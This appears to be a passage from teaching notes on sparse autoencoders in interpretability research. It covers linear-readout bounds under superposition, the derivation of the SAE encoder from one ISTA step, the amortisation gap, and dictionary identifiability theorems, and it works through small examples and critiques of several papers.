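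and applies to any choice of atoms and probes. To prove it, Garg and colleagues put the response of every probe to every atom in an m × m matrix. The rank of this matrix is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A matrix of low rank cannot have such a diagonal unless some other entries are large, and this holds within every sufficiently large block. A counting argument then finds one probe with large responses to 2k other atoms, at least k of them with the same sign. When those k features are all active, the reading is wrong by more than ε.

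Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not change the order of the bound for on/off features. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example. The ReLU greatly reduced the average error there but still failed when both features were on, and the bound requires success on every combination.

### A million features with 100 active

In their paper on why SAEs fail on new combinations of features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare how many dimensions are needed to recover a million features when 100 are active. Compressed sensing needs 920, the figure quoted in the recovery lesson, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical model width of 4,096 lies between the two, which suggests that such a model could hold the features but that linear probes could not recover all of them.

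Students should reproduce the figure of 20,000 before using it. It is (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000), with an unknown constant set to 1, as in the calculation of 920. The constant in the lower bound also depends on ε, and Garg and colleagues don't give its value.

The example is also outside the range of their main lower bound, which requires ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√m, or 2.24 here. An error that large is trivial to stay within, because feature values lie between −1 and 1 and a decoder that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1. The version of the bound for on/off features requires only k < √m, which the example satisfies, but its proof uses a lemma that appears to need more than about 4k³ features, or four million here.

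The upper bound does have an explicit constant. With ε = 0.5, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per feature. The formula describes how the number of dimensions grows with k and m, but it gives poor estimates at this size.

A weaker requirement gives a much smaller number. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of active features and then draws the atoms at random. With failure probability δ and no noise, linear reading succeeds if

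d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required width now grows with k instead of k², because the interference terms partly cancel. The table compares the results for the same example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 where they apply.

| Basis of the estimate | Decoder | Combinations covered | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, constant set to 1 | Non-linear | Every one | 920 |
| L1 threshold, random dictionary | Non-linear | Typical ones | 1,300 |
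| Fixed-set guarantee | Linear | One chosen in advance | 15,300 |
| Linear lower bound, constant set to 1 | Linear | Every one | 20,000 |
| Linear upper bound, explicit constant | Linear | Every one | 2.2 million |

At a width of 4,096, Vompa's formula guarantees that a linear probe can read about 26 active features out of a million. Linear probes might read more in a trained model, since its atoms are not random and most combinations of features never occur in text. The figure of 20,000 therefore does not show that linear probes cannot read the features in real models. That figure also assumes a million features with 100 active at once, and nobody has measured either number.

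### The evidence in language models

Superposition is established in toy networks, but in language models it is still a plausible hypothesis. The main argument for it is indirect. Producing good text seems to require far more distinctions than a layer has dimensions, and it is mathematically possible for a layer to represent them if few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their findings from toy networks generalise to real ones.

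Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition because they can arise without it, as the example of a single on/off neuron showed. Rotation can also produce them. If two features each align with a different neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees in the plane of the two neurons makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain orthogonal and so are not in superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though the layer had enough neurons for every feature. Random initial weights put several features on one neuron, and regularisation kept them there.

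Klindt and colleagues found evidence for part of the superposition hypothesis. In an image network, the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball approximates the representation of a picture containing both. The effect was significant over ten examples and absent from the raw pixels. This suggests that features combine by addition, as in x = Dz, but does not show that there are more features than dimensions.

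In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) try to measure superposition directly. They train an SAE, compute each latent's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares as the effective number of features. If 1,000 latents had equal shares, the count would be 1,000, or two features per neuron in a layer of 500 neurons. The measure correlated at 0.94 with the known answer in toy models, and it gave no more than one feature per neuron in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined.

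Applying this measure to a language model, though, requires assuming that SAE latents are the network's features. An SAE that splits one feature into several latents would raise the count without any change in the network, so the measure cannot independently confirm superposition. Stronger evidence would be a set of features, named in advance and more numerous than the layer's dimensions, that a single decoder could read accurately on new text.

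## Deriving the autoencoder from a sparse coding algorithm

If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, reading them accurately requires a non-linear method. An SAE's encoder is one such method, and a lecturer can derive it on the board from an algorithm that solves the sparse coding problem exactly. The derivation also shows students what the encoder leaves out of that algorithm.

### One step of iterative soft thresholding

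Take the dictionary D as known and look for the non-negative code that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The ½ only tidies the derivative, so λ here is half the λ in the SAE loss given earlier. Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) repeats two moves. It shifts z by a step of size η in the direction that most reduces the squared error, which is Dᵀ(x − Dz). It then lowers every coefficient by ηλ and replaces negative results with zero. Together the moves are

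z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

Students often ask where the ReLU comes from. It follows from the L1 penalty and the ban on negative coefficients. If the first move takes a coefficient to v, then max(0, v − ηλ) is the non-negative u that minimises (u − v)²/(2η) + λu, where the first term keeps u near v and the second penalises larger values of u.

Now start from z = 0 and set η = 1. One step gives

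z = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ)

This is an SAE encoder with tied weights (the rows of W are the atoms) and a bias of −λ for every latent. Replacing x with x − b adds the centring.

A careful student may object that η = 1 is too large for ISTA, which is guaranteed to converge if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. With unit atoms, the eigenvalues add up to m and at most d of them are non-zero, so the largest is at least m/d. For an SAE 32 times as wide as its layer, the guarantee therefore requires η below 1/16. This does not affect the single-step derivation, because from z = 0 any η gives η·ReLU(Dᵀx − λ). A smaller η activates the same latents on a smaller scale, and learned weights can make up the difference.

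### Two atoms with inner product 0.6

Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), x = d₁ and λ = 0.2. The inner products with x are 1 and 0.6, so the single step gives (0.8, 0.4). The second latent is active only because its atom overlaps with d₁.

With η = 1, which is small enough for this dictionary, the later steps simplify to

z₁ ← ReLU(0.8 − 0.6z₂) and z₂ ← ReLU(0.4 − 0.6z₁)

Each latent now suppresses the other in proportion to their overlap. The code goes from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.56, 0), then (0.8, 0.064), (0.76, 0) and (0.8, 0), where it stays. Students can check that this is the exact solution. The remainder is 0.2d₁, and its inner product with d₁ is 0.2, which equals the penalty. Its inner product with d₂ is 0.12, which is below the penalty, so the second latent stays at zero. The first coefficient is 0.8 instead of 1 because the L1 penalty shrinks it, and more steps cannot remove this shrinkage.

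A higher threshold also removes the false activation, but it can miss weak features. At λ = 0.6 the single step gives (0.4, 0). The signal 0.5d₂ has inner products of 0.3 and 0.5, so both latents are zero at that threshold, whereas the exact solution at λ = 0.2 is (0, 0.3). In general, the threshold must be at least 0.6a to keep the second latent at zero on the signal a·d₁, and below b to detect b·d₂. One threshold can do both only if each feature's weakest activation is more than 0.6 times the other's strongest.

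One-pass encoding can also miss a strong feature at every threshold. For example, with the three atoms at 120 degrees from the recovery lesson, a signal made of the first atom plus half the second has inner products of 0.75, 0 and −0.75 with the atoms. The tied encoder therefore finds only the first atom, even with λ = 0. Non-negative ISTA with a small λ converges to nearly (1, 0.5, 0), the code that produced the signal.

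### What training adds

An SAE learns W and c instead of setting them to Dᵀ and −λ. For the two atoms above, it could learn the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the interference-free probes from the superposition lesson. With no bias, the encoder would then return (1, 0) for x = d₁, which is better than the exact L1 solution, where the coefficient shrinks. An overcomplete dictionary cannot have such a row for every atom. Learned biases give each latent its own threshold, as if each had its own λ, which helps when features differ in their typical strength.

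The other possible addition is more steps. The ISTA update can be rewritten as

z ← ReLU(Sz + Bx − θ)

with S = I − ηDᵀD, B = ηDᵀ and every entry of θ equal to ηλ. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept this form but learned the matrices and thresholds from data. They trained a network of a few such steps to reproduce the exact codes for a given dictionary. Their method is called learned ISTA, or LISTA, and it allows negative coefficients, so its threshold acts on both sides of zero. At z = 0 the term Sz vanishes. An SAE encoder is therefore a one-step, non-negative LISTA encoder, and the matrix it lacks is the one through which latents compete.

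LeCun's group at NYU had earlier tried something close to the one-step version. According to a page from the group, that encoder used a linear map, a sigmoid and a trainable gain for each unit, but it generally failed to predict sparse codes, and this failure led to LISTA. Gregor and LeCun report that one version of their method matched the accuracy of the classical algorithm it imitated, using a tenth of the computation. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA needs 10 to 20 steps, while FISTA, which adds momentum to ISTA, needs 100 to 300.

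Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that this speed can come from exploiting the distribution of the inputs, which a trained network can do but ISTA and FISTA do not. This suggests that an encoder tuned to the usual combinations of features may do badly on unusual ones.

LISTA and the SAE differ in training as well as in number of steps. LISTA is trained to reproduce correct codes for a given dictionary, whereas an SAE has no correct codes to train on, only a reconstruction loss, and learns its dictionary at the same time. Two texts are useful for preparing this lesson. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) covers LISTA and the SAE in one section, and *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) shows how to stack ISTA steps as the layers of a network.

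### SAE variants as inference rules

The derivation gives a different encoder for each way of enforcing sparsity. If the code may have at most k non-zero entries, the thresholding move keeps the k largest sums unchanged, and one step from zero is a TopK encoder. If each active latent adds a fixed penalty, the thresholding move keeps a sum v when v²/2 exceeds that penalty. One step from zero is then a JumpReLU encoder, which keeps any sum above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns its thresholds during training.

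The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which Valérie Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the inference procedure instead. It selects atoms one at a time, like the orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) in the K-SVD lesson, but unlike OMP it never refits earlier coefficients. The table compares the encoders on the two-atom dictionary, with tied weights, for inputs whose true codes are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5).

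| Encoder | Sparsity rule | Inference | Code for d₁ | Code for d₁ + 0.5d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Subtract 0.2 from every sum | One pass | (0.8, 0.4) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| TopK, k = 2 | Keep the two largest sums | One pass | (1, 0.6) | (1.3, 1.1) |
| JumpReLU | Keep sums above 0.7 | One pass | (1, 0) | (1.3, 1.1) |
| Matching pursuit | Stop after two atoms | One atom at a time | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.32) |
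| Exact L1 | Penalty with λ = 0.2 | Repeat until stable | (0.8, 0) | (0.875, 0.375) |

TopK and JumpReLU avoid shrinkage but not interference. TopK also keeps k coefficients regardless of how many atoms the signal contains. With k = 1, it encodes d₁ correctly but misses d₂ in the second signal. Matching pursuit gives d₁ too large a coefficient on the second signal, because 0.3 of the 1.3 comes from d₂. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this case to argue for FISTA, which adjusts all the coefficients jointly. They say FISTA reaches the correct values, but the last row shows that it still shrinks them. OMP returns (1, 0.5) exactly.

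Results on language models are more mixed than those on two atoms. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but took much longer to train and did worse at sparse probing, a test of whether a few latents can predict a label. The choice of rule also affects which atoms an SAE learns, because the encoder is active throughout training. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stresses that the objective, the sparsity mechanism and the normalisation of the atoms jointly determine the geometry of the learned features.

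One can also keep the procedure and change the prior. Olshausen and Field interpreted the code as the most probable one under a prior, and the same interpretation applies to SAEs, whose encoder approximates that code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, note that the SAE's prior treats neighbouring patches of an image as independent, so shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged. When they added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share part of their code, the SAE recovered the concepts in artificial data better in 288 of 300 settings, but it reconstructed real activations slightly less well, mostly in the fine detail.

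### Checking a translation table

With the derivation on the board, a class can check the table of matching terms in Zhong's lecture row by row.

| Row | Classical entry | SAE entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Signals with a sparse code in some dictionary | Hidden states at one layer | Sparsity is assumed for signals but is a hypothesis about hidden states |
| Latents | Sparse coefficients showing which atoms are present | Individual, monosemantic concepts | Coefficients also say how much of each atom is present, and a latent may not match any one concept |
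| Encoder | "Analysis operator", often an iterative algorithm such as the LASSO | Linear layer, bias and ReLU | The LASSO is a problem and ISTA an algorithm that solves it; the SAE encoder has the form of one ISTA step |
| Decoder | Dictionary of atoms | Feature directions | Correct, apart from the added bias b |
| Optimisation | Basis pursuit | SAE training | Basis pursuit finds codes for a fixed dictionary; SAE training also learns the dictionary |

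The term "analysis operator" in the third row is unfortunate, because in signal processing it normally means a fixed linear map such as Dᵀ, with no iteration.

The last row does the most harm because it can lead students to mistake theorems about codes for theorems about dictionaries. The table also describes basis pursuit as minimising reconstruction error under a sparsity constraint, but the recovery lesson uses a different version. Basis pursuit belongs in the encoder row, and the classical counterpart of SAE training is dictionary learning, for example by K-SVD.

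### Why one pass cannot recover every code

The amortisation gap is how much worse an encoder's codes are than the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder has this gap whenever the dictionary is overcomplete and signals may combine two or more atoms. This holds even if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property.

To prove this for non-negative codes, suppose that ReLU(Wx) returns the correct code for every signal with at most two atoms, and let P = WD. Since x = Dz, the encoder's sums before the ReLU are Wx = Pz.

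1. If only atom i is active, with weight 1, its sum must be 1, so Pᵢᵢ = 1.
2. If atoms i and j are both active with weight 1, the sum for i must still be 1, so Pᵢⱼ = 0.
3. This is true of every pair, so P is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m.
4. But P is the product of W and D, so its rank is at most d, which is less than m.

Adding a bias does not help, because the encoder must output the correct weight for atom i both when that weight is 1 and when it is 2, which forces the atom's bias to be zero. The same argument applies to TopK and JumpReLU, since both leave the sums they select unchanged.

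The condition that signals may combine two atoms is necessary. In the 120-degree dictionary, ReLU(Dᵀx) recovers every one-atom code exactly, because the sums for the other two atoms are negative. But when the signal is the sum of the first two atoms, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), the right atoms at half their true weights.

Teachers should state the theorem's scope whenever they cite it. It requires exact values for every possible sparse code, so an encoder that is off by 1% on one rare combination counts as a failure. It does not estimate the size of the gap on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues explain why the theorem does not contradict earlier proofs that one-pass encoders can succeed with high probability on randomly drawn codes if their weights start near the true dictionary. The theorem also does not cover encoders with several steps or layers, such as LISTA.

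### Measuring the gap with known features

To see how much the gap matters in practice, O'Neill and colleagues generated signals of dimension 8 from 16 atoms, with three active at a time. They tested an SAE against an encoder with hidden layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), classical sparse coding, and inference-time optimisation, which keeps the SAE's dictionary but solves for each code afresh. They scored each method by pairing each latent with a true feature and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

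With encoders trained directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms. With the true dictionary supplied instead, solving for each code from scratch scored highest, and the MLPs beat the SAE encoder by nearly 10%. The encoder was the weak part of the SAE in both tests, as the theorem suggests.

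The result changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Solving for the sparse codes from scratch with the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as the SAE. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than either, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one.

The absolute scores need careful interpretation because the paper describes the active coefficients as normally distributed, so half of them are negative. A method that outputs only non-negative codes could match only the positive values. Even if it matched those perfectly, its codes would correlate with the full set of coefficients at only about 0.73. This may partly explain why the best scores with the true dictionary were only around 0.75.

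O'Neill and colleagues also trained an SAE, an MLP encoder and an iterative sparse coder, each with 16,896 latents, on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each of 500 latents per method, then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The median F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. The researchers attribute the sparse coder's result to poor tuning and have no explanation for the MLP's higher score.

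They conclude that interpretable latents do not require a simple encoder. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address Bricken and colleagues' worry about features that the network cannot access, because an explanation score does not measure whether the network uses a latent.

### Replacing the encoder after training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked which part of a trained SAE is at fault. They also used artificial signals with known atoms, but tested the SAE on new combinations of features. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in testing.

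They ran FISTA with each SAE's dictionary and compared the resulting codes with the SAE's own. For comparison, they also ran FISTA with the true dictionary and ran DL-FISTA, a classical method that learns its own dictionary by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates. With ten active features and 5,000 training samples, the correlation scores were as follows.

| Dictionary | Inference | Score |
|---|---|---|
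| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | About the same |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | About 0.75 to 0.95 |
| True | FISTA | Near-perfect |

The DL-FISTA scores are those for the smaller problems. By 10,000 features its score had fallen to about 0.3.

Better inference thus left the SAE's score almost unchanged, while a better dictionary raised it much more. The learned atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. More data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this difference between DL-FISTA and the SAEs an amortisation gap, but the methods differ in their dictionaries as well as their encoders, so it is not an amortisation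 gap in the sense used here.

Several details in the paper's appendix weaken the claim that the dictionary is the main fault. The SAEs trained with an L1 penalty used a weight of 0.0001, a thousandth of FISTA's. In the smaller problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, so they were hardly sparse, and they might have learned better atoms with a stronger penalty. Tuning FISTA's penalty also helped somewhat. With 5,000 features, it raised the score on some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4. The true dictionary scored 0.95, so better inference closed about a fifth of the gap.

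The TopK SAE, which is sparse by design, is the clearest exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. Only about half of the latents its own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was the weaker part. The advantage disappeared at 5,000 features, where neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA found the right directions.

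### Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on language models by how accurately a simple classifier could sort texts using each method's codes. They averaged the accuracy over eight datasets and three random seeds.

| Model | Latents | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
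| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. On Pythia-70M, its lead of 0.17 percentage points is about as large as the variation between seeds in the raw-activation score. The Pythia run used only 50,000 training tokens, or about 24 per latent, so it is weak evidence about SAEs trained on billions of tokens.

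These results show that sparse coding is practical with 16,384 latents, but not that a real SAE's dictionary is at fault. DL-FISTA changes both the dictionary and the inference, and the paper doesn't report running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary for either model. No combinations of concepts were deliberately withheld from the texts, so the failure seen in the artificial data remains untested in language.

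Other researchers have changed only the inference on language models, with results that depend on the measure. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran extra ISTA steps on trained SAE dictionaries and got better reconstructions but almost the same probing scores. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B and measured the share of the model's predictive performance that remained when reconstructions replaced the activations. For the most compressed dictionaries, that share rose by 0.073 and 0.118, respectively. At a larger size, the encoder accounted for most of the difference from an ordinary SAE. Matching pursuit was much slower, however, processing about 13,000 tokens per second against 1.8 million.

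### How far the two accounts conflict

The two papers, both co-written by David Klindt, agree on more than their abstracts suggest. Both find that FISTA or a similar solver does very well with the true dictionary but gains little with one that an SAE has learned from artificial data. The later experiments do not contradict the theorem, which concerns the encoder's errors for a given dictionary and does not say that these errors are the largest.

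As a remedy, O'Neill and colleagues recommend stronger encoders, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend better ways of learning dictionaries. In a small test with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The encoder recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but mapped the new combination onto features that had appeared together in training. An MLP encoder may therefore narrow the gap on ordinary data without making an SAE reliable on unusual inputs.

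Even so, a faulty dictionary may result from a faulty encoder. During training, each atom moves in proportion to its latent's activation times the remainder x − Dz, as in Olshausen and Field's update. For x = d₁ in the two-atom example, the exact code (0.8, 0) leaves d₂ unchanged. The one-pass code (0.8, 0.4) leaves the remainder 0.2d₁ − 0.4d₂. After the update and rescaling to length 1, d₂ points closer to d₁, although it played no part in the signal. Other signals may turn it back, but a wrong activation always applies a correction to the wrong atom.

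Replacing the encoder after training cannot undo such changes. The frozen-dictionary experiments therefore show where the error is in a finished SAE but not what caused it. Finding the cause would require training SAEs that differ only in their encoder and comparing their atoms with the true ones. O'Neill and colleagues came close to this with their MLP, whose dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's in the small artificial problem. This suggests that better inference during training can produce better atoms, at least at that size.

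## Explaining what identifiability theorems do and do not promise

Because nobody knows the true atoms for a language model, trust in an SAE's dictionary has to rest partly on theorems about when data determine the dictionary behind them. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the atoms. The conclusion that an SAE finds the network's features needs a yes to four separate questions:

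1. Given the dictionary, does each signal have only one sparse code?
2. Given the data, does only one dictionary provide sparse codes for every signal?
3. Does training find that dictionary?
4. Does the network use its atoms?

The three atoms at 120 degrees from the recovery lesson show how the answers can differ. Suppose every signal is a positive multiple of one atom, and all three atoms occur. Each signal then has only one code with a single active atom. The data lie along three rays, so only one dictionary of three atoms can give every signal such a code. Training could still miss that dictionary, for example if one latent stops firing early on. The network also might not use all of it. If the next layer uses only the first coordinate of x, it cannot distinguish the second atom from the third, because that coordinate is −0.5 for both.

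Spark, coherence and the restricted isometry property (RIP) are about whether the sparse code is unique for a given dictionary. The theorems below are mostly about whether the dictionary itself is unique, and none of them is about whether the network uses the dictionary's features.

### Why the codes must be sparse and varied

Put the signals side by side as the columns of a matrix X and their codes as the columns of Z, so that X = DZ. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

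DZ = (DM)(M⁻¹Z)

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹Z gives the same reconstruction as D with Z, so we cannot choose between them by reconstruction error alone.

Sparsity can. Take the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let M rotate them by 45 degrees. The signal (1, 0) used one atom before the rotation and needs two afterwards, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. If the data include a one-atom signal for every atom, and the new codes must be equally sparse, then M⁻¹ has to turn each code with one non-zero entry into another such code. Every column of M⁻¹ then has a single non-zero entry, so M can only reorder the atoms, rescale them or flip their signs. No theorem can rule out those changes. (With an overcomplete dictionary, codes can also change by a null vector, so a full proof has to do more than restrict M.)

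Sparsity does not help identify features that always occur together. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the true atoms, both are active in every signal, and neither weight is ever more than twice the other. Unit atoms along (2, 1) and (1, 2) then reconstruct every signal with non-negative weights, again using at most two atoms. The L1 penalty favours these wrong atoms, for the same reason it favoured merging such features in the earlier example. The data determine the plane that contains the two features but not the two directions within it. Signals in which one feature appears without the other would identify those directions.

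### Four theorems about dictionaries

A small case shows how varied data can determine an overcomplete dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has five atoms in four dimensions, any four of them independent, and each signal combines two atoms. Every signal then lies in one of ten planes, one for each pair of atoms. Any two signals lie in some plane through the origin, so a third signal in the same plane is needed to show that it is one of the ten. Two of these planes meet along an atom's line if they share that atom, and otherwise only at the origin. The atoms can therefore be read off from the ten planes, and thirty signals are enough to find them, three for each plane.

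Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a general version in *On the Uniqueness of Overcomplete Dictionaries, and a Practical Way to Retrieve Them* (2006). The dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its atoms when the following conditions hold. Every code has exactly k non-zero entries, with k below half the spark. Every possible set of k atoms has at least k + 1 signals. There is no noise, and there are no coincidences such as signals from different sets falling in the same k-dimensional subspace. The proof describes a search through groups of signals, but it would take far too long to run. The "practical way" in the title is K-SVD, which the theorem does not guarantee will succeed.

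Hillar and Sommer (2011; journal version 2015) showed in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that randomly drawn codes avoid the troublesome coincidences with probability 1. The result again requires k + 1 codes for each set of k atoms. Under these conditions, any learning method that reconstructs all the signals exactly, using at most k atoms for each, has found the original dictionary and codes. The paper does not provide a method guaranteed to find such a reconstruction.

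These sample sizes are far too large for an SAE. With 24,576 latents and 32 active at once, there are about 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets of active atoms, while Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion activation vectors. However, the sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. In the artificial test of K-SVD, with 50 atoms and three active, the sufficient number is 78,400 signals, but K-SVD recovered most of the atoms from 1,500.

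Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, needed far fewer signals because they assumed a square, invertible dictionary. In their model, each coefficient is non-zero independently with a small probability and then takes a random value centred on zero. Since D is invertible, every row of Z is a combination of the rows of X. Adding rows of Z together fills in their zeros, so the original rows are the sparsest combinations of the rows of X. About d log d signals are enough to make the factorisation unique. They also proved that, for codes with up to roughly √d non-zero entries, a practical algorithm finds this factorisation from about d² log² d signals by solving a series of linear programs.

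This method fails when the dictionary is overcomplete. A row of Z is a linear combination of the rows of X only if some linear probe recovers that feature exactly, and the superposition lesson showed that such probes cannot exist for every feature when there are more features than dimensions.

*Sparse and Spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2015) proves that, with high probability, the L1 objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. The result covers overcomplete dictionaries, noise and some outliers. It assumes that the atoms have low cumulative coherence and that the active coefficients have random, uncorrelated signs. The number of signals required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem does not rule out other local minima or guarantee that training from a random start will reach the one near the true dictionary.

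| Result | Codes | Noise | Signals | Overcomplete? | Practical algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | Exactly k active, every combination present | None | k + 1 per combination | Yes | None with a guarantee |
| Hillar and Sommer | At most k active, random values | None | k + 1 per combination | Yes | No |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright | Independent and random | None | About d log d for uniqueness, d² log² d for the algorithm | No | Yes |
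| Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach | k active, random signs | Allowed | Polynomial | Yes | Only a nearby local minimum |

Other theorists have proved that particular algorithms recover overcomplete dictionaries. Agarwal and colleagues proved this in 2013 for alternating minimisation, the two-step pattern of classical dictionary learning, and Arora and colleagues in 2014 for further algorithms. These proofs also assume that the codes are drawn at random and that the atoms overlap little.

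An SAE fails several of these conditions because its reconstructions have errors, its codes are usually non-negative, and language contains only a small, highly patterned selection of the possible combinations. The theorems therefore do not apply to it as they stand, and its dictionary may or may not be unique.

### An SAE with extremely sparse features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no biases and no sparsity penalty. It assumes that the data have no noise and that the features are independent and non-negative. Each feature is zero with probability S, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

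They conclude that when the features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true directions are an optimal dictionary. The codes can still be badly wrong. In one of their examples, three atoms 120 degrees apart have weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

Students should work out how much of this error comes from the encoder. The three atoms sum to zero, so the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector as the true weights. No inference method could detect the third feature from that vector. But a better encoder could have returned 0.4 and 0.2 for the other two features, which is the sparsest non-negative code.

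The positive result holds when S is close to 1. Almost every non-empty input then contains only one feature, so nothing interferes with that feature and the SAE recovers it exactly. This condition is severe, because 95% of non-empty inputs contain a single feature only if the average input contains about 0.1 features. By comparison, the GPT-2 SAEs in the recovery lesson average between 12 and 71 active latents per token.

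The assumption about inner products is also restrictive. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise non-positive inner products, so the result covers at most two features per dimension. The paper's experiments on synthetic data exceed this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. Each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which agrees with the theory's prediction, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

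Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique at extreme sparsity when the SAE has as many latents as features. A hand calculation shows that uniqueness needs a further condition. In the example, four features lie in the plane along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true atoms and the same atoms rotated by 45 degrees both reconstruct every signal exactly. The rotated dictionary uses two latents for a signal that contains one feature, but the loss does not depend on the number of active latents, so both dictionaries reach zero loss. This is another example of the matrix M, in an SAE trained on reconstruction alone. Allowing only one active latent would rule out the rotated dictionary.

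As a remedy, the paper gives some activation dimensions more weight in the reconstruction loss. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. A higher score does not show that the latents are closer to the true features.

### Agreement between training runs

Because the true features are unknown, Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. An SAE is nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the latents, with sign changes where needed, brings both the dictionaries and the codes of the two SAEs within small tolerances of each other.

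Researchers can measure whether two SAE training runs on any network learn the same features. If they don't, at least one run has missed the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that either run found them, since two SAEs trained on the features that always occur together could both learn the incorrect features (2, 1) and (1, 2).

#### A shared dictionary with different codes

The definition requires the codes to agree as well as the dictionaries, because matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes. Suppose two SAEs both have atoms along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). One can reconstruct the signal (1, 1) from the first two atoms and the other from the last two. Both reconstructions are exact, but no latent is active in both codes.

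Nelson and colleagues prove a general version for any k ≥ 2 by constructing a dictionary whose atoms all lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Such a dictionary cannot reconstruct anything outside that subspace. The theorem does not show that training produces dictionaries like this, so the claim that ordinary SAEs are unstable needs experimental evidence.

#### Conditions that guarantee agreement

Their positive theorem replaces the RIP with a condition on atoms that the SAE uses. For two random inputs, at most 2k atoms are active on either one. The dictionary satisfies the approximate RIP at level δ if, for any code z that uses only these atoms, ‖Dz‖² is between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖².

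The proof uses the same geometry as the five-atom example. Each set of active atoms spans a flat patch of activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct accurately, each patch of one SAE nearly coincides with a patch of the other. If two patches of one SAE share exactly one atom, the corresponding patches of the other also share exactly one, and the proof matches these two shared atoms to each other.

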